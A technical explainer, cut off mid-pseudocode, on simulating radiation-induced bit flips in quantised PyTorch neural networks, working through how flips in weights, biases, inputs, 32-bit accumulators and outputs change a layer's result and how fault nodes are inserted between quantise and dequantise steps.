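# Bit-flip fault injection into the tensors of quantised PyTorch networks, compared with corrupting only the weights

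## Background: how a quantised layer computes and where bit flips come from

Fault injection means deliberately putting errors into a system to see how they affect its output. For neural networks, this usually means flipping a bit (changing a 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0) in one of the numbers the network uses, then checking whether the network's answer is still right. Such flips happen in real chips, especially in space and in aircraft, and engineers who want to run a neural network there need to know how many flips it can take before its answers go wrong.

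The simplest test, weight-only corruption, is to flip bits in the network's weights, the numbers fixed by training and stored in memory, and then run the network as usual. A running network also produces many temporary numbers, and faults can hit those too. In *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025) corrupt these temporary numbers by adding bit-flipping operations to the computation. Their tool, from KU Leuven and the Belgian company Magics Technologies, runs on PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for building neural networks. The faults that either method can imitate depend on which numbers a network holds, in what format, and for how long.

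### What a layer computes

An inference is one run of a trained network on one input, such as a picture for which the network outputs ten scores, one for each possible label. The data pass through a series of layers as tensors, multi-dimensional arrays of numbers that are PyTorch's basic unit of storage. A layer's weights and biases stay the same from one inference to the next, while its activations are computed afresh for each input and passed on.

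Each output value of a typical layer comes from one small calculation. The layer multiplies every input x by its own weight w, adds up the products, and adds a constant, the bias b:

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and often then applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. A convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, computes this sum at many positions in the image, using the same weights each time.

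Specialised chips (accelerators) do many of these sums in parallel. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple design. The chip first loads the bias into an accumulator, a register that holds a running sum. A grid of small processing elements then multiplies weights by inputs, and the accumulator adds up the products. When the sum is complete, the chip moves it to memory for the next layer.

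### From real numbers to integers

Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which cover a wide range but make arithmetic computationally demanding. Quantisation replaces them with small integers. According to Nagel and colleagues, going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory for a tensor by a factor of 4 and the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of about 16. These reductions are useful on a satellite, where power is scarce.

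The version that Vinck and colleagues use is symmetric quantisation. It maps a real value x to an integer and back with a single scale factor s:

$$x_{int} = \text{clamp}\left(\text{round}\left(\frac{x}{s}\right),\; -2^{b-1},\; 2^{b-1}-1\right), \qquad \hat{x} = s \cdot x_{int}$$

Here b is the number of bits, and clamp replaces any value outside the two limits with the nearer limit. With 8 bits, the limits are −128 and 127. If the scale factor s is 0.05, the value 1.98 becomes 39.6, which rounds to 40 and represents 2.0. The value 7.0 would need the integer 140, so it clips to 127 and represents 6.35. A larger scale factor clips fewer values but rounds more coarsely.

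"Symmetric" means that the integer 0 always stands for the real number 0. Asymmetric schemes add an offset, called the zero-point. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) uses an offset in the scheme that Google adopted for TensorFlow Lite, its software for running networks on phones. *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference* (2021) explains that some symmetric schemes use all of −128 to 127 and others stop at −127. Jacob and colleagues kept their weights off −128 to allow a faster multiplication routine, so in such a network only a fault could put that value in a weight.

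Chips store these signed integers in two's complement, which makes addition simple. The leftmost bit of an 8-bit integer counts for −128, and the other seven count for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. So 00110010 is 32 + 16 + 2 = 50, and 11101100 is −128 + 64 + 32 + 8 + 4 = −20. In a 32-bit integer the leftmost bit counts for −2,147,483,648. The bits of one number therefore count for very different amounts.

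Inputs, weights and outputs usually take 8 bits, while the accumulator takes 32 to prevent overflow. The largest product of two signed 8-bit integers is (−128) × (−128) = 16,384. Adding two such products overflows a signed 16-bit integer, but a signed 32-bit accumulator can hold the sum of 131,071 of them.

The bias is also stored in 32 bits. Jacob and colleagues set its scale to the input scale times the weight scale, which is the accumulator's scale, so the chip can add the bias to the sum directly. They use 32 bits because a layer adds each bias to many outputs, so a rounding error in it would shift them all in the same direction.

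The next layer expects 8-bit inputs, and so the chip has to shrink the accumulator. This step is requantisation. The chip multiplies the accumulator by

M = (input scale × weight scale) / output scale,

rounds the result to an integer, and clips it to the 8-bit range. If the clipping limits start at 0 instead of −128, the same step also does the work of a ReLU.

### One neuron, worked through

In this example, a neuron has four inputs, an input scale of 0.05, a weight scale of 0.01 and an output scale of 0.1. The accumulator's scale is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so the integer bias of 100 represents 0.05.

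| Input | Weight | Product | Accumulator afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| bias | – | – | 100 |
| 40 (2.0) | 50 (0.5) | 2000 | 2100 |
| −20 (−1.0) | 30 (0.3) | −600 | 1500 |
| 100 (5.0) | −10 (−0.1) | −1000 | 500 |
| 60 (3.0) | 25 (0.25) | 1500 | 2000 |

The accumulator ends at 2000. The multiplier M is 0.0005 / 0.1 = 0.005, so the output integer is 2000 × 0.005 = 10, which represents 10 × 0.1 = 1.0. The same sum in real numbers gives 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.05 = 1.0.

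An integer-only chip cannot multiply by M = 0.005 directly. Jacob and colleagues write M as a number between 0.5 and 1 divided by a power of two, here 0.64 / 2⁷. The chip multiplies by 0.64 in fixed-point arithmetic to get 1280, then shifts the result right by seven bits to get 10.

Requantisation discards information. Every accumulator value from 1901 to 2099 produces the output 10, so an error of up to 99 in either direction from 2000 does not affect this neuron's output. An error in one of the accumulator's high bits changes the output, because 2000 fills only 11 of the 32 bits and the high bits represent values far larger than the neuron's usual sums.

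### Imitating integers in PyTorch

Researchers rarely have the target chip. They use graphics processors and a library whose ordinary operations run in 32-bit floating point, so they imitate the integer chip with fake quantisation. Fake quantisation applies the full formula above, rounding a value to the integer grid and converting it straight back. The result is a floating-point number that an 8-bit integer could have represented. PyTorch's *torch.fake_quantize_per_tensor_affine* does this. With a scale of 0.1 and limits of 0 and 255, it turns 0.0552 into 0.1, 0.9730 into 1.0, and −1.0780 into 0.

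For the worked neuron, a PyTorch layer would multiply 2.0 by 0.5, −1.0 by 0.3 and so on, and get 1.0 without any integer multiplication. Nagel and colleagues recommend this kind of simulation because it is much easier to set up than a run on real quantised hardware and works on graphics processors. It also lets training continue with the rounding in place, which is why Jacob and colleagues originally added fake-quantisation operations to their training graphs.

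An ordinary fake-quantised network usually has quantisers on the weights and activations, but its bias often stays in floating point because rounding it to 32 bits changes almost nothing. The accumulator is never represented as an integer either, so the network cannot reproduce a bit flip in a 32-bit integer accumulator. PyTorch's ready-made *FakeQuantize* module does not solve this because it emulates only 8-bit types. Vinck and colleagues quantise and dequantise five values per layer: the 8-bit input and weight, the 32-bit bias and accumulator, and the 8-bit output.

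PyTorch also plans to delete its older quantisation module, which matters to anyone building such a tool now. A notice in PyTorch's *Quantization* (2019), a documentation page last updated in May 2026, announces the plan and directs users to a separate library, torchao.

### What flips bits

A memory cell or register holds a bit as a small amount of electric charge or as the state of a few transistors. An energetic particle that passes through the silicon frees charge along its path, and if enough of it collects at one cell, the cell switches state. This event, called a single-event upset (SEU), leaves the circuit undamaged, and the cell works normally once it is rewritten.

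In space the particles are cosmic rays, particles from the Sun, and protons trapped in the Earth's magnetic field. Near the ground they are mostly neutrons, produced when cosmic rays hit the atmosphere. Neutrons carry no charge, but they react with atoms in the chip and release charged particles. The neutron flux at an airliner's cruising altitude is about 300 times that at sea level. In October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus suddenly lost altitude, injuring several people. Airbus attributed the incident to a bit flip from solar radiation or cosmic rays, and airlines grounded some 6,000 planes to update their software.

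Besides radiation, bit flips can come from electromagnetic interference, ageing hardware and attacks, according to Antmicro's *SEU vulnerability testing with Faultergeist* (2026). A memory cell at a lower voltage needs less disturbance to change state, so running memory below its rated voltage saves energy but causes more errors. Attackers can flip bits deliberately with "row hammer", in which a program repeatedly reads the same rows of a memory chip until cells in neighbouring rows leak their charge. They have used this to gain control of computers.

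The right way to simulate bit flips depends on their cause. Radiation particles strike at random. Antmicro, a company that designs electronics and open-source hardware tools, models their arrival as a Poisson process, in which hits occur independently at a steady average rate. An attacker picks the bits that do the most harm, so experiments that flip random bits are relevant to radiation but of little use for studying sabotage.

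### How long a fault lasts

A particle can do more or less harm depending on where it lands. A hit on the example neuron's accumulator causes a transient fault. It may make one output wrong for one input, but the next inference starts again from a correct bias. A hit on the memory that holds the weight 50 causes a persistent fault, because every later inference uses the wrong weight until something rewrites that memory. A flip in a copy of the weight fetched for a single calculation is transient, since the original in memory is still correct. Physical defects, such as a cell that always reads 1, are a separate problem because rewriting the data does not fix them.

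Error-correcting memory deals with many of the persistent faults. The common version stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data, which lets it correct one flipped bit in the word and detect two. Some systems also "scrub" their memory, reading it through at intervals and writing back corrected data before a second bit can flip in the same word. The flight recorders of the Cassini spacecraft, launched in 1997, used commercial memory chips with error correction, and their telemetry showed a nearly constant rate of about 280 correctable errors a day for two and a half years. The number more than quadrupled on one day in November 1997, during a burst of solar particles.

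The check bits protect a stored word from when the system writes it until it reads it back, but they don't protect a value inside a multiplier or an unprotected register. If a flip changes the accumulator from 2000 to another value, the chip requantises the wrong sum and writes the wrong output to memory, which then computes valid check bits for it. Memory protection can also be partial. DDR5 chips correct errors internally but do not send the check bits along with the data, so errors on the way to the processor need a separate code.

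Designers can protect the arithmetic too, for instance with three copies of a circuit and a majority vote, but that more than triples the area and power of the protected circuit. Vinck and colleagues hope that neural networks need less of this protection because they have redundancy of their own. Measuring how much less requires experiments with faults.

### Where to run the experiments

The most realistic experiment puts a working chip in a particle beam. This reproduces the physical cause of bit flips, but it is expensive and requires both the finished chip and a suitable facility. Register-transfer-level (RTL) simulation instead models every register at every clock cycle, so the experimenter can flip any bit and follow the effects. In *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator*, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2024) used RTL simulation to study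 an accelerator whose multiply-and-add units form a grid, because it let them observe each hardware block. Software injection flips bits in the network's tensors inside a library such as PyTorch, without a chip or a model of one.

*Emulating the Effects of Radiation-Induced Soft-Errors* describes a software emulator that takes its error rates and fault patterns from radiation tests of a real memory chip.

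Vinck and colleagues describe software injection as less accurate than low-level injection, but faster, more accessible and independent of any one hardware design. An RTL simulation runs slowly and needs the chip's design files, which manufacturers often keep private. Speed matters because a useful estimate needs many flips over many inputs. For each number of faults, Vinck and colleagues ran a full test set of 10,000 images three times, so each point on a curve took 30,000 inferences.

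## What one flipped bit does in each tensor of a layer

### The size of the error in an integer

Number the bits of an integer from the right, starting at 0, so that bit j has the place value 2^j. Flipping bit j from 0 to 1 adds 2^j to the integer, and flipping it from 1 to 0 subtracts 2^j. The leftmost bit works the other way round: turning on bit 7 of an 8-bit integer subtracts 128. The real value is the integer times the scale factor s, so the size of the error is

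$$|\text{error}| = s \cdot 2^{j}$$

In the worked neuron, the weight is stored as 50 with a scale of 0.01, so it represents 0.5. A flip in bit 0 turns it into 51, or 0.51. A flip in bit 6 turns it into 114, or 1.14, and a flip in bit 7 turns it into −78, or −0.78. Any single flip leaves the weight between −1.28 and 1.27, the range of a signed 8-bit integer at this scale.

The old value determines the direction of the error but not its size. A flip in bit 6 moves a weight of 0.03 and a weight of 0.5 by 0.64 each, which is about 21 times the first weight and 1.3 times the second.

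*MCEL* (2026), a paper on training quantised networks to tolerate bit errors, writes the error as k·Δ, where Δ is the quantisation step (the scale factor) and k is the number of steps the flip crosses. This makes formats of different widths easy to compare. If an 8-bit and a 4-bit format cover the same range of real values, flipping the top bit moves a value by about half that range in both (128 of 255 steps with 8 bits, 8 of 15 with 4 bits).

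Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, derive the expected squared error of a neuron's sum when every weight bit flips independently with a small probability p. For B-bit integer weights it is approximately

$$p \cdot \frac{4^{B}-1}{3} \cdot \sum_i x_i^2$$

For 8-bit weights the fraction equals 21,845, and the sign bit alone supplies 128² = 16,384 of that, or 75%. The fraction grows steeply with B, and the paper concludes that lower precision makes a network more resilient. But this formula measures errors in integer steps. A 4-bit weight that covers the same real range as an 8-bit weight needs steps 17 times as large, which multiplies its squared error by 289. In integer steps, its expected squared error is only 257 times smaller. So at equal range and equal p, the two formats have about the same expected squared error. The difference between integers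 of any width and floating-point numbers is much larger.

### The same flip in a floating-point number

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that form an integer e, and 23 mantissa bits m that form the fraction after a leading 1:

$$x = (-1)^{\text{sign}} \times 2^{e-127} \times 1.m$$

A flip in exponent bit p changes e by 2^p, so it multiplies x by 2 to the power of ±2^p. Flipping the lowest exponent bit doubles or halves x, and flipping the highest multiplies or divides it by 2^128, about 3 × 10^38.

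*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) works out the error from each kind of bit flip in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps the eight exponent bits of the 32-bit format but has only seven mantissa bits. A sign flip produces an error of twice the number's magnitude, and a mantissa flip produces an error of at most half the magnitude. An exponent flip from 1 to 0 shrinks the number towards zero, so the error cannot exceed the number's magnitude, while an exponent flip from 0 to 1 has no such limit.

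Flipping the top exponent bit can make a value larger or smaller in magnitude, and the worked neuron has an example of each. Its weight 0.5 has e = 126, or 01111110 in binary. The flip gives e = 254, and the weight becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Its input 2.0 has e = 128, or 10000000. The flip gives e = 0, and the input becomes exactly 0. Every number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in the top exponent bit. Most trained weights are that small, so this flip nearly always increases a weight's magnitude.

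If the neuron ran in 32-bit floating point, the flipped weight times the input 2.0 would be 2^128, just beyond the largest number the format can hold. The product and the sum would both become infinity, and ReLU would pass that on unchanged. In the integer neuron, the worst output any single flip can cause is 127, which represents 12.7.

The bit position alone is a poor guide to the damage from a flip in a floating-point value, because the size of the error also depends on the old value. In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) flipped single bits in one layer of activations in ResNet8, a small image classifier, with 65,536 flips for each bit position they plotted. Flipping bit 30, the top exponent bit, had little or no visible effect on accuracy for some ranges of activation values and caused a steep drop for others. They saw the same pattern for bit 27.

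Experiments on language models match the arithmetic about which bits are dangerous. Ko and colleagues injected errors into the weights and activations of Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, at one bit position at a time. Sign and mantissa flips made little difference until about one bit in 100,000 was wrong. When they flipped the top exponent bit, an average of 0.15 flips per run was enough to reduce accuracy to roughly that of random guessing in one run in 100.

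The float16 format has only five exponent bits, so the worst flip multiplies a number by 2^16 = 65,536, turning 0.5 into 32,768. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), a study of faults during language-model inference, reports that flips in the top exponent bit of float16 cut a Phi model's accuracy on a set of yes/no questions to 62.79%, while flips in other positions left it between 80.46% and 92.89%. The study ranks formats by how well a model recovers from a flip, with quantised integers first, then float16, float32 and bfloat16. The last two have eight exponent bits.

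PyTorch stores a fake-quantised weight as a float, while the chip stores it as an integer, for example 0.5 in PyTorch and 50 on the chip. A simulation of the chip has to flip a bit of the integer, because flipping a bit of the float could produce 1.7 × 10^38, which is far outside the range of the chip's 8-bit weights.

### Flipping the worked neuron's values one at a time

Without faults, the example neuron adds four products and a bias to reach 2000, multiplies by M = 0.005, and outputs 10, which represents 1.0. Each row below shows the effect of flipping one bit and leaving everything else correct.

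| Flipped bit | Value before and after | Accumulator | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 2000 | 10 (1.0) |
| weight, bit 6 | 50 → 114 | 4560 | 23 (2.3) |
| input, bit 6 | 40 → 104 | 5200 | 26 (2.6) |
| bias, bit 6 | 100 → 36 | 1936 | 10 (1.0) |
| accumulator, bit 20 | 2000 → 1,050,576 | 1,050,576 | 127 (12.7) |
| accumulator, bit 31 | 2000 → −2,147,481,648 | −2,147,481,648 | −128, and 0 after ReLU |
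| output, bit 6 | 10 → 74 | 2000 | 74 (7.4) |

Four of the rows flip bit 6, which changes the integer by 64 each time, but the output moves by anything from 0 to 64 steps, depending on what the layer does with the error afterwards. The layer multiplies an error in a weight by the corresponding input, so the flip adds 64 × 40 = 2560 to the accumulator, which requantisation reduces to 12.8 output steps. It multiplies an error in an input by the weight, which gives 64 × 50 = 3200, or 16 steps. It adds the bias without multiplying it, so the accumulator drops by only 64, or 0.32 of an output step, and rounding removes the error. A flip in the output happens after requantisation, so the output changes by the full 64 steps.

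A weight flip can therefore be harmless or serious depending on the input that the weight multiplies. Flipping bit 6 of the second weight turns 30 into 94. Its input is −20, so the accumulator falls by 1280 and the output falls from 10 to 4. With an input of 0, the flip would have no effect. Zeros are common because ReLU produces them, and Bacellar and colleagues list such sparsity among the properties that make a network resilient, because only the non-zero inputs contribute to the error.

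Flipping the sign bit of the first weight does more damage in this example than flipping any of its other bits. It changes the weight from 50 to −78, which lowers the accumulator by 5120 to −3120. The output becomes −16, and ReLU replaces it with 0.

### Low accumulator bits round away and high bits clip

Flipping bit j of the accumulator changes the output by 0.005 × 2^j steps, before rounding and clipping. Across the 32 bits, the change ranges from 0.005 steps to more than ten million.

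| Accumulator bit | Change in the accumulator | Output steps before clipping | Output of the worked neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 1 to 64 | 0.005 to 0.32 | 10 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.64 | 9 |
| 10 | 1024 | 5.12 | 5 |
| 12 | 4096 | 20.48 | 30 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 81.92 | 92 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 163.84 | 127 |
| 16 to 30 | 65,536 or more | 328 or more | 127 |
| 31 | 2,147,483,648 | 10.7 million | −128 |

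Flipping any of the seven lowest bits has no effect on this neuron's output because its sum, 2000, is exactly in the middle of the range that rounds to 10. A sum of 2090 also rounds to 10, but flipping bit 4 raises it to 2106, which rounds to 11. A flip in one of these low bits can change the output by at most one step. If the sums are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, a flip in bit 0 changes the output about once in 200 times and a flip in bit 6 about once in three.

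At the other end, a flip in bit 16 moves the output by 328 steps, which is more than the 255 steps between −128 and 127. An output that was inside this range therefore always lands outside it and is clipped to −128 or 127. The same is true of every higher bit. A flip in bit 15 moves the output by only 164 steps, but it also always causes clipping. Any sum whose output is inside the range is smaller than 32,768 in magnitude, so its bit 15 is 1 if the sum is negative and 0 otherwise. The flip therefore always moves the sum further from zero, and 164 steps in that direction takes the output outside the range.

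*Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2025) simulates an accelerator that allows only powers of two as multipliers, so requantisation becomes a right shift. If the shift is eight places, the multiplier is 1/256, or about 0.0039, which is close to the worked neuron's 0.005. For a sum within range, the 8-bit output is then bits 8 to 15 of the accumulator, apart from rounding. The shift discards the eight bits below this window, and a flip in any of the sixteen bits above it makes the chip clip. The paper points out that requantisation masks faults at both ends of the accumulator. The masking is much better at the low end, though, because losing a low bit barely changes the output, while clipping a huge error still leaves the output at the edge of its range.

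Most of those high bits hold no information in a fault-free run. In a convolution with 3×3 kernels and 16 input channels, each output is the sum of 144 products. If every product took its largest possible value, the sum would be 144 × 16,384 = 2,359,296, which fits in 23 bits even with a small bias added. The top nine of the 32 bits therefore only repeat the sign. In the slides for their 2024 conference talk, Vinck and colleagues warn of this "overdimensioned accumulator" and attribute the sensitivity of the 32-bit values in their experiments to flips in such unused bits.

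The effect of a flip in the accumulator also depends on when it happens. In the worked neuron, the accumulator holds 100, 2100, 1500 and 500 before reaching its final sum of 2000. Bit 10 of 500 is 0, so flipping it at that point adds 1024, which makes the final sum 3024 and the output 15. Bit 10 of 2000 is 1, so flipping it at the end subtracts 1024, and the output is 5.

### What ReLU hides

ReLU keeps positive values and turns negative ones into 0, so the effect of a flip in the accumulator depends on the sign of the result. The worked neuron's sum of 2000 is positive and small, so bits 16 to 30 are all 0. Flipping any of them adds a large number, and clipping sets the output to 127, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Only flipping the sign bit makes the sum negative, and clipping then sets the output to −128, which ReLU turns into 0.

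Now take a neuron whose sum is −2000. Its correct output is −10, which ReLU replaces with 0. In two's complement, negative numbers of small magnitude have 1s in all their high bits, so flipping bit 20 subtracts 1,048,576 and gives −1,050,576. Clipping gives −128, and ReLU gives 0, which is the right answer. Flipping any single bit from 0 to 30 also leaves the output after ReLU at 0, because the sign bit doesn't change and the sum stays negative. Flipping bit 31 makes the sum 2,147,481,648, and the output jumps from 0 to 127.

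ReLU therefore hides 31 of the 32 possible flips in a negative accumulator. Among bits 16 to 31, flipping any of 15 bits sends the output to 127 when the sum is positive, but only one bit does so when it is negative. If half the accumulators in a layer are negative, a random flip in those 16 bits sends the output to 127 about half the time.

This protection applies only to a flip in the finished sum. A neuron whose final sum is −2000 may have a partial sum of +1500 halfway through, and a flip in bit 20 at that moment adds more than a million, so the neuron outputs 127. The protection doesn't cover a flip in the bias either. If the bias is +100, a flip in its bit 20 makes the sum large and positive even at positions where the correct sum is negative.

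Bacellar and colleagues analyse ReLU in general and view it less favourably. When the correct sum is positive, ReLU passes an upward error in full, while a downward error can reduce the output by at most its correct value. They rank ReLU as the least resilient of the activation functions they compare because nothing limits the upward errors. It falls below sigmoid and tanh, which level off at a fixed maximum. That ranking suits floating-point networks, but in an 8-bit network clipping also limits the output of ReLU.

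Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch of a feature map, has a similar bias. A value that drops to 0 changes the output only if it was the largest in its patch, while a value that jumps to 127 always passes through. The last layer of a classifier usually has no ReLU after it, and a flip there that raises a wrong label's score to 127 can directly change the predicted label.

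### How long each fault lasts and how far it spreads

The example layer in the rest of this section is a convolution with 3×3 kernels, 16 input channels and 32 output channels. Its input is a 32×32 feature map, padded with zeros so that the output is also 32×32. Each output channel has its own kernel of 3 × 3 × 16 = 144 weights and one bias, and the layer applies them at all 1,024 output positions.

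| Fault site | Output values that one flip can change | How long the fault lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | up to 1,024, all in one channel | until something rewrites the weight |
| Bias | 1,024, one whole channel | until something rewrites the bias |
| Input | up to 288, at 9 positions in all 32 channels | one inference |
| Accumulator | 1 | one inference |
| Output | 1 | one inference |

A single weight contributes to every position of its output channel except where it meets padding at the edge of the map, so a weight in the corner of the kernel affects 961 positions. The layer multiplies the error in the weight by a different input value at each position, so the output error follows the pattern of one input channel, large where that channel is active and absent where it is zero.

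A flipped bit in a bias also affects the whole channel, but it adds the same error to every sum. If bit 20 of a bias of 100 flips, nearly every value in the channel becomes 127, and the channel no longer carries any information about the image. If the bias is negative, the same flip subtracts more than a million from every sum, and after ReLU the whole channel is 0.

An error in one input element reaches every output channel, but only at neighbouring positions. The 3×3 kernel covers the element at nine positions in each of the layer's 32 output channels, so the error enters 288 sums, each time multiplied by a different weight. An element at the edge of the map enters only six sums per channel, and one in a corner only four.

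*FT-CNN* (2020), a method that uses checksums to find and repair errors in convolutions, relies on this difference. It arranges the output as a grid with one row per block of input and one column per block of weights, so a fault in the input can corrupt at most one row, and a fault in a weight at most one column. The repairs also depend on how long each fault lasts. The method reloads a damaged weight from the stored model, but if an input is damaged, it repairs only the output, because the program discards the input after the convolution.

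A flip in the accumulator or the output changes one output value. The error spreads in the next layer, where that value is an input. If the next layer has 3×3 kernels and 64 output channels, the wrong value enters up to 576 sums. In a plain chain of layers, flipping a bit in one layer's output is the same fault as flipping that bit in the next layer's input.

Experiments have to match these lifetimes. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) tested 500 sets of weight faults, keeping each set in place for 1,000 images because an application typically loads its weights into memory once. For faults in layer outputs, it drew new faults for every image, and 100 passes over the images gave 100,000 different fault settings.

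A weight fault can also be short-lived. In *Exploring the Trade-Off Between Structured Pruning and Fault Tolerance*, Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2026) assume that error-correcting codes protect the main memory, so they inject weight flips only into the local copy in the processing element that does the arithmetic. Such a flip can still affect many positions of the output channel during one inference, because chips reuse the local copy instead of fetching the weight from memory again.

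### Scale factors, a sixth site

The layer also stores the numbers it uses for requantisation, which for the worked neuron are 0.64 and a shift of 7. In binary, 7 is 0111. If bit 0 of the shift flips, the shift becomes 6 and every output doubles, so the neuron gives 20 instead of 10. If bit 2 flips, the shift becomes 3, and the neuron's output rises to 160 and clips to 127. If bit 3 flips, the shift becomes 15, and every sum that used to produce an output inside the 8-bit range now rounds to 0.

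One flipped bit in a multiplier can corrupt all 32,768 outputs of the example layer if the whole layer shares that multiplier, or one full channel if each channel has its own. If the scheme uses a zero-point, a flip there shifts every value that uses it by the same amount.

Bacellar and colleagues describe these faults as rare but potentially catastrophic. They give the chance that a random flip in a layer's stored bits hits the shared parameters as the number of bits in those parameters divided by the layer's total. For the example layer, with 4,608 8-bit weights and one 32-bit scale factor, the chance is 32 / 36,896, or about one in 1,150.

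Few simulations inject faults into scale factors. The tool of Vinck and colleagues injects faults into five tensors per layer but leaves the scale factors intact. *GoldenEye* (Mahmoud, Tambe and colleagues, 2022) presents a PyTorch simulator that can also flip bits in "hardware metadata", the extra data that a number format needs besides the values themselves, and describes it as the first to do so. The low odds make it reasonable to leave scale factors out of a study of random radiation faults if the network stays in service for a short time or its memory has error correction, but they do not justify doing so in a study of attacks.

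### How many bits each site holds

The example layer holds the following numbers during one inference.

| Site | Values | Bits per value | Total bits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4,608 | 8 | 36,864 | 2.5% |
| Biases | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 0.07% |
| Inputs | 16,384 | 8 | 131,072 | 8.9% |
| Accumulators | 32,768 | 32 | 1,048,576 | 70.9% |
| Outputs | 32,768 | 8 | 262,144 | 17.7% |
| All | | | 1,479,680 | 100% |

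Vinck and colleagues (2026) put the bits of all five sites in one list of addresses and flip one at random in each inference. In this layer, such a flip would land in an accumulator 71% of the time and in a weight 2.5% of the time, so flipping bits only in the stored weights leaves out the other 97.5% of the bits. Half of the accumulator flips would hit bits 16 to 31. If half of the sums are negative, about half of those flips would set an output value to 127, the top of its range. That is roughly 18% of all random flips in the layer.

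These shares vary a great deal between layers. With the usual 8-bit weights and 32-bit accumulators, the ratio of accumulator bits to weight bits is

$$\frac{4 \cdot H \cdot W}{k^2 \cdot C_{in}}$$

where H and W are the height and width of the output map, k is the kernel size and C_in is the number of input channels. For the example layer this is 4096 / 144, or about 28. Convolutional networks usually shrink the map and add channels as they go deeper, which pushes the ratio down. A 3×3 convolution with 256 input and 256 output channels on a 4×4 map has 4,718,592 weight bits and only 131,072 accumulator bits. Weights make up 96% of that layer and accumulators 2.7%.

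Counting bits this way wrongly treats every value as equally exposed to radiation. Particles hit physical registers and memory cells, and the example layer's 32,768 accumulator values all pass through far fewer registers. A chip with a single processing element has one 32-bit accumulator register, while the weights occupy 36,864 bits of memory for the whole run. If that memory is unprotected and all cells are equally sensitive, a particle is 1,152 times as likely to corrupt a weight as the accumulator.

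The balance changes again when memory is protected. In a simple processing element with an 8-bit input register, an 8-bit weight register and a 32-bit accumulator, the accumulator has 32 of the 48 register bits, or 67%, which is close to its 71% share in the table. It also holds its running sum for all 144 multiplications, so an early error stays in the sum until the end. Jonckers and colleagues (2025) say the accumulator is the weakest register in their accelerator because of this long exposure and the wide range of a 32-bit number.

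## Inserting fault nodes into a quantised PyTorch graph

The accumulator holds 71% of the example layer's bits, but an ordinary PyTorch layer exposes only its inputs, weights, biases and output. To flip a bit in the accumulator, a simulation must first compute the integer that the chip would hold there. Vinck and colleagues do this by surrounding each layer's operation with quantisation steps, and they add a fault node, an operation that flips chosen bits, inside each step.

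### Five modules around one operation

PyTorch computes a network as a graph of operations, each of which takes tensors from earlier operations and passes on its result. In the tool, a layer runs its normal operation, for example a convolution, in 32-bit floating point, with five quantisation modules around it. Each module's name combines a letter for its tensor with the tensor's width in bits. The i8 (input), w8 (weight) and b32 (bias) modules come before the operation, and the o32 (accumulator) and o8 (output) modules come after it.

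Each module splits fake quantisation into a quantise (Q) step, which produces the integer, and a dequantise (DQ) step, which converts it back to a real number. The fault node goes between the two steps because that is the only point where the tensor contains the integers that the chip would store.

In the worked neuron, a flip in bit 10 of the accumulator goes through the modules like this:

1. The i8, w8 and b32 modules convert the first input from 2.0 to 40 and back, the first weight from 0.5 to 50 and back, and the bias from 0.05 to 100 and back. They treat the other inputs and weights the same way, and their fault nodes flip nothing.
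2. The operation multiplies and adds in floating point and returns 1.0.
3. The o32 module divides 1.0 by the accumulator's scale, 0.0005, and gets 2000. Its fault node flips bit 10, which leaves 976, and the DQ half returns 0.488.
4. The o8 module divides 0.488 by 0.1, rounds 4.88 to 5, and returns 0.5.

The output integer is 5 instead of 10, as it would be on the integer chip. The next layer receives 0.5 and carries the error forward without special handling.

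Before each forward pass, the tool draws bits from the whole network, one for each fault the user requests. A simple way to do this is to number every bit and draw from the numbers. In the example layer, the weights could take numbers 0 to 36,863, the biases the next 1,024, the inputs the next 131,072, and the accumulators the 1,048,576 after that, starting at 168,960. If the program draws 200,020, the fault is at offset 31,060 in the accumulator bits. Each accumulator has 32 bits, so this is bit 20 of accumulator value 970, which is in row 30, column 10 of the first output channel.

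The program needs the shape of every activation tensor to number the bits, and a trial run with one image provides these shapes. It should also select bits without repeats, since flipping the same bit twice restores it.

A saved PyTorch model contains weights, biases and some settings such as scale factors. Weights and biases make up only 2.6% of the example layer's bits. The inputs, accumulators and outputs have no values until the network runs, so nobody can corrupt them by editing the file. The list of faults drawn before the pass therefore contains only addresses (tensor, element and bit), and the fault node flips the bit in whatever value arrives at that address.

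The nodes cover only the numbers in the layer's arithmetic. Vinck and colleagues assume that the hardware protects the control path, the circuits that direct the computation, and they focus on the data path because it takes up most of a chip's area. They also ignore cases where one particle flips several bits. The layer's operation returns only a finished sum, so the o32 node cannot reproduce a flip halfway through the addition, like the one that gave 15 instead of 5 in the worked neuron.

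### The fault node in pseudocode

The 2025 paper describes the tool with a flowchart but does not link to any code, so anyone using the method has to write the fault node themselves. The sketch below combines one quantisation module with its fault node. Here x is the tensor, s is its scale factor, b is its width in bits, and *faults* is the list of addresses that fall in this tensor.

```
function quantise_with_faults(x, s, b, faults):
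    low  = -2^(b-1)
    high =  2^(b-1) - 1
    q = clamp(round(float64(x) / s), low, high)  # recover the integer
    q = to_integer(q, b)                         # int8 or int32
    for (element, j) in faults:
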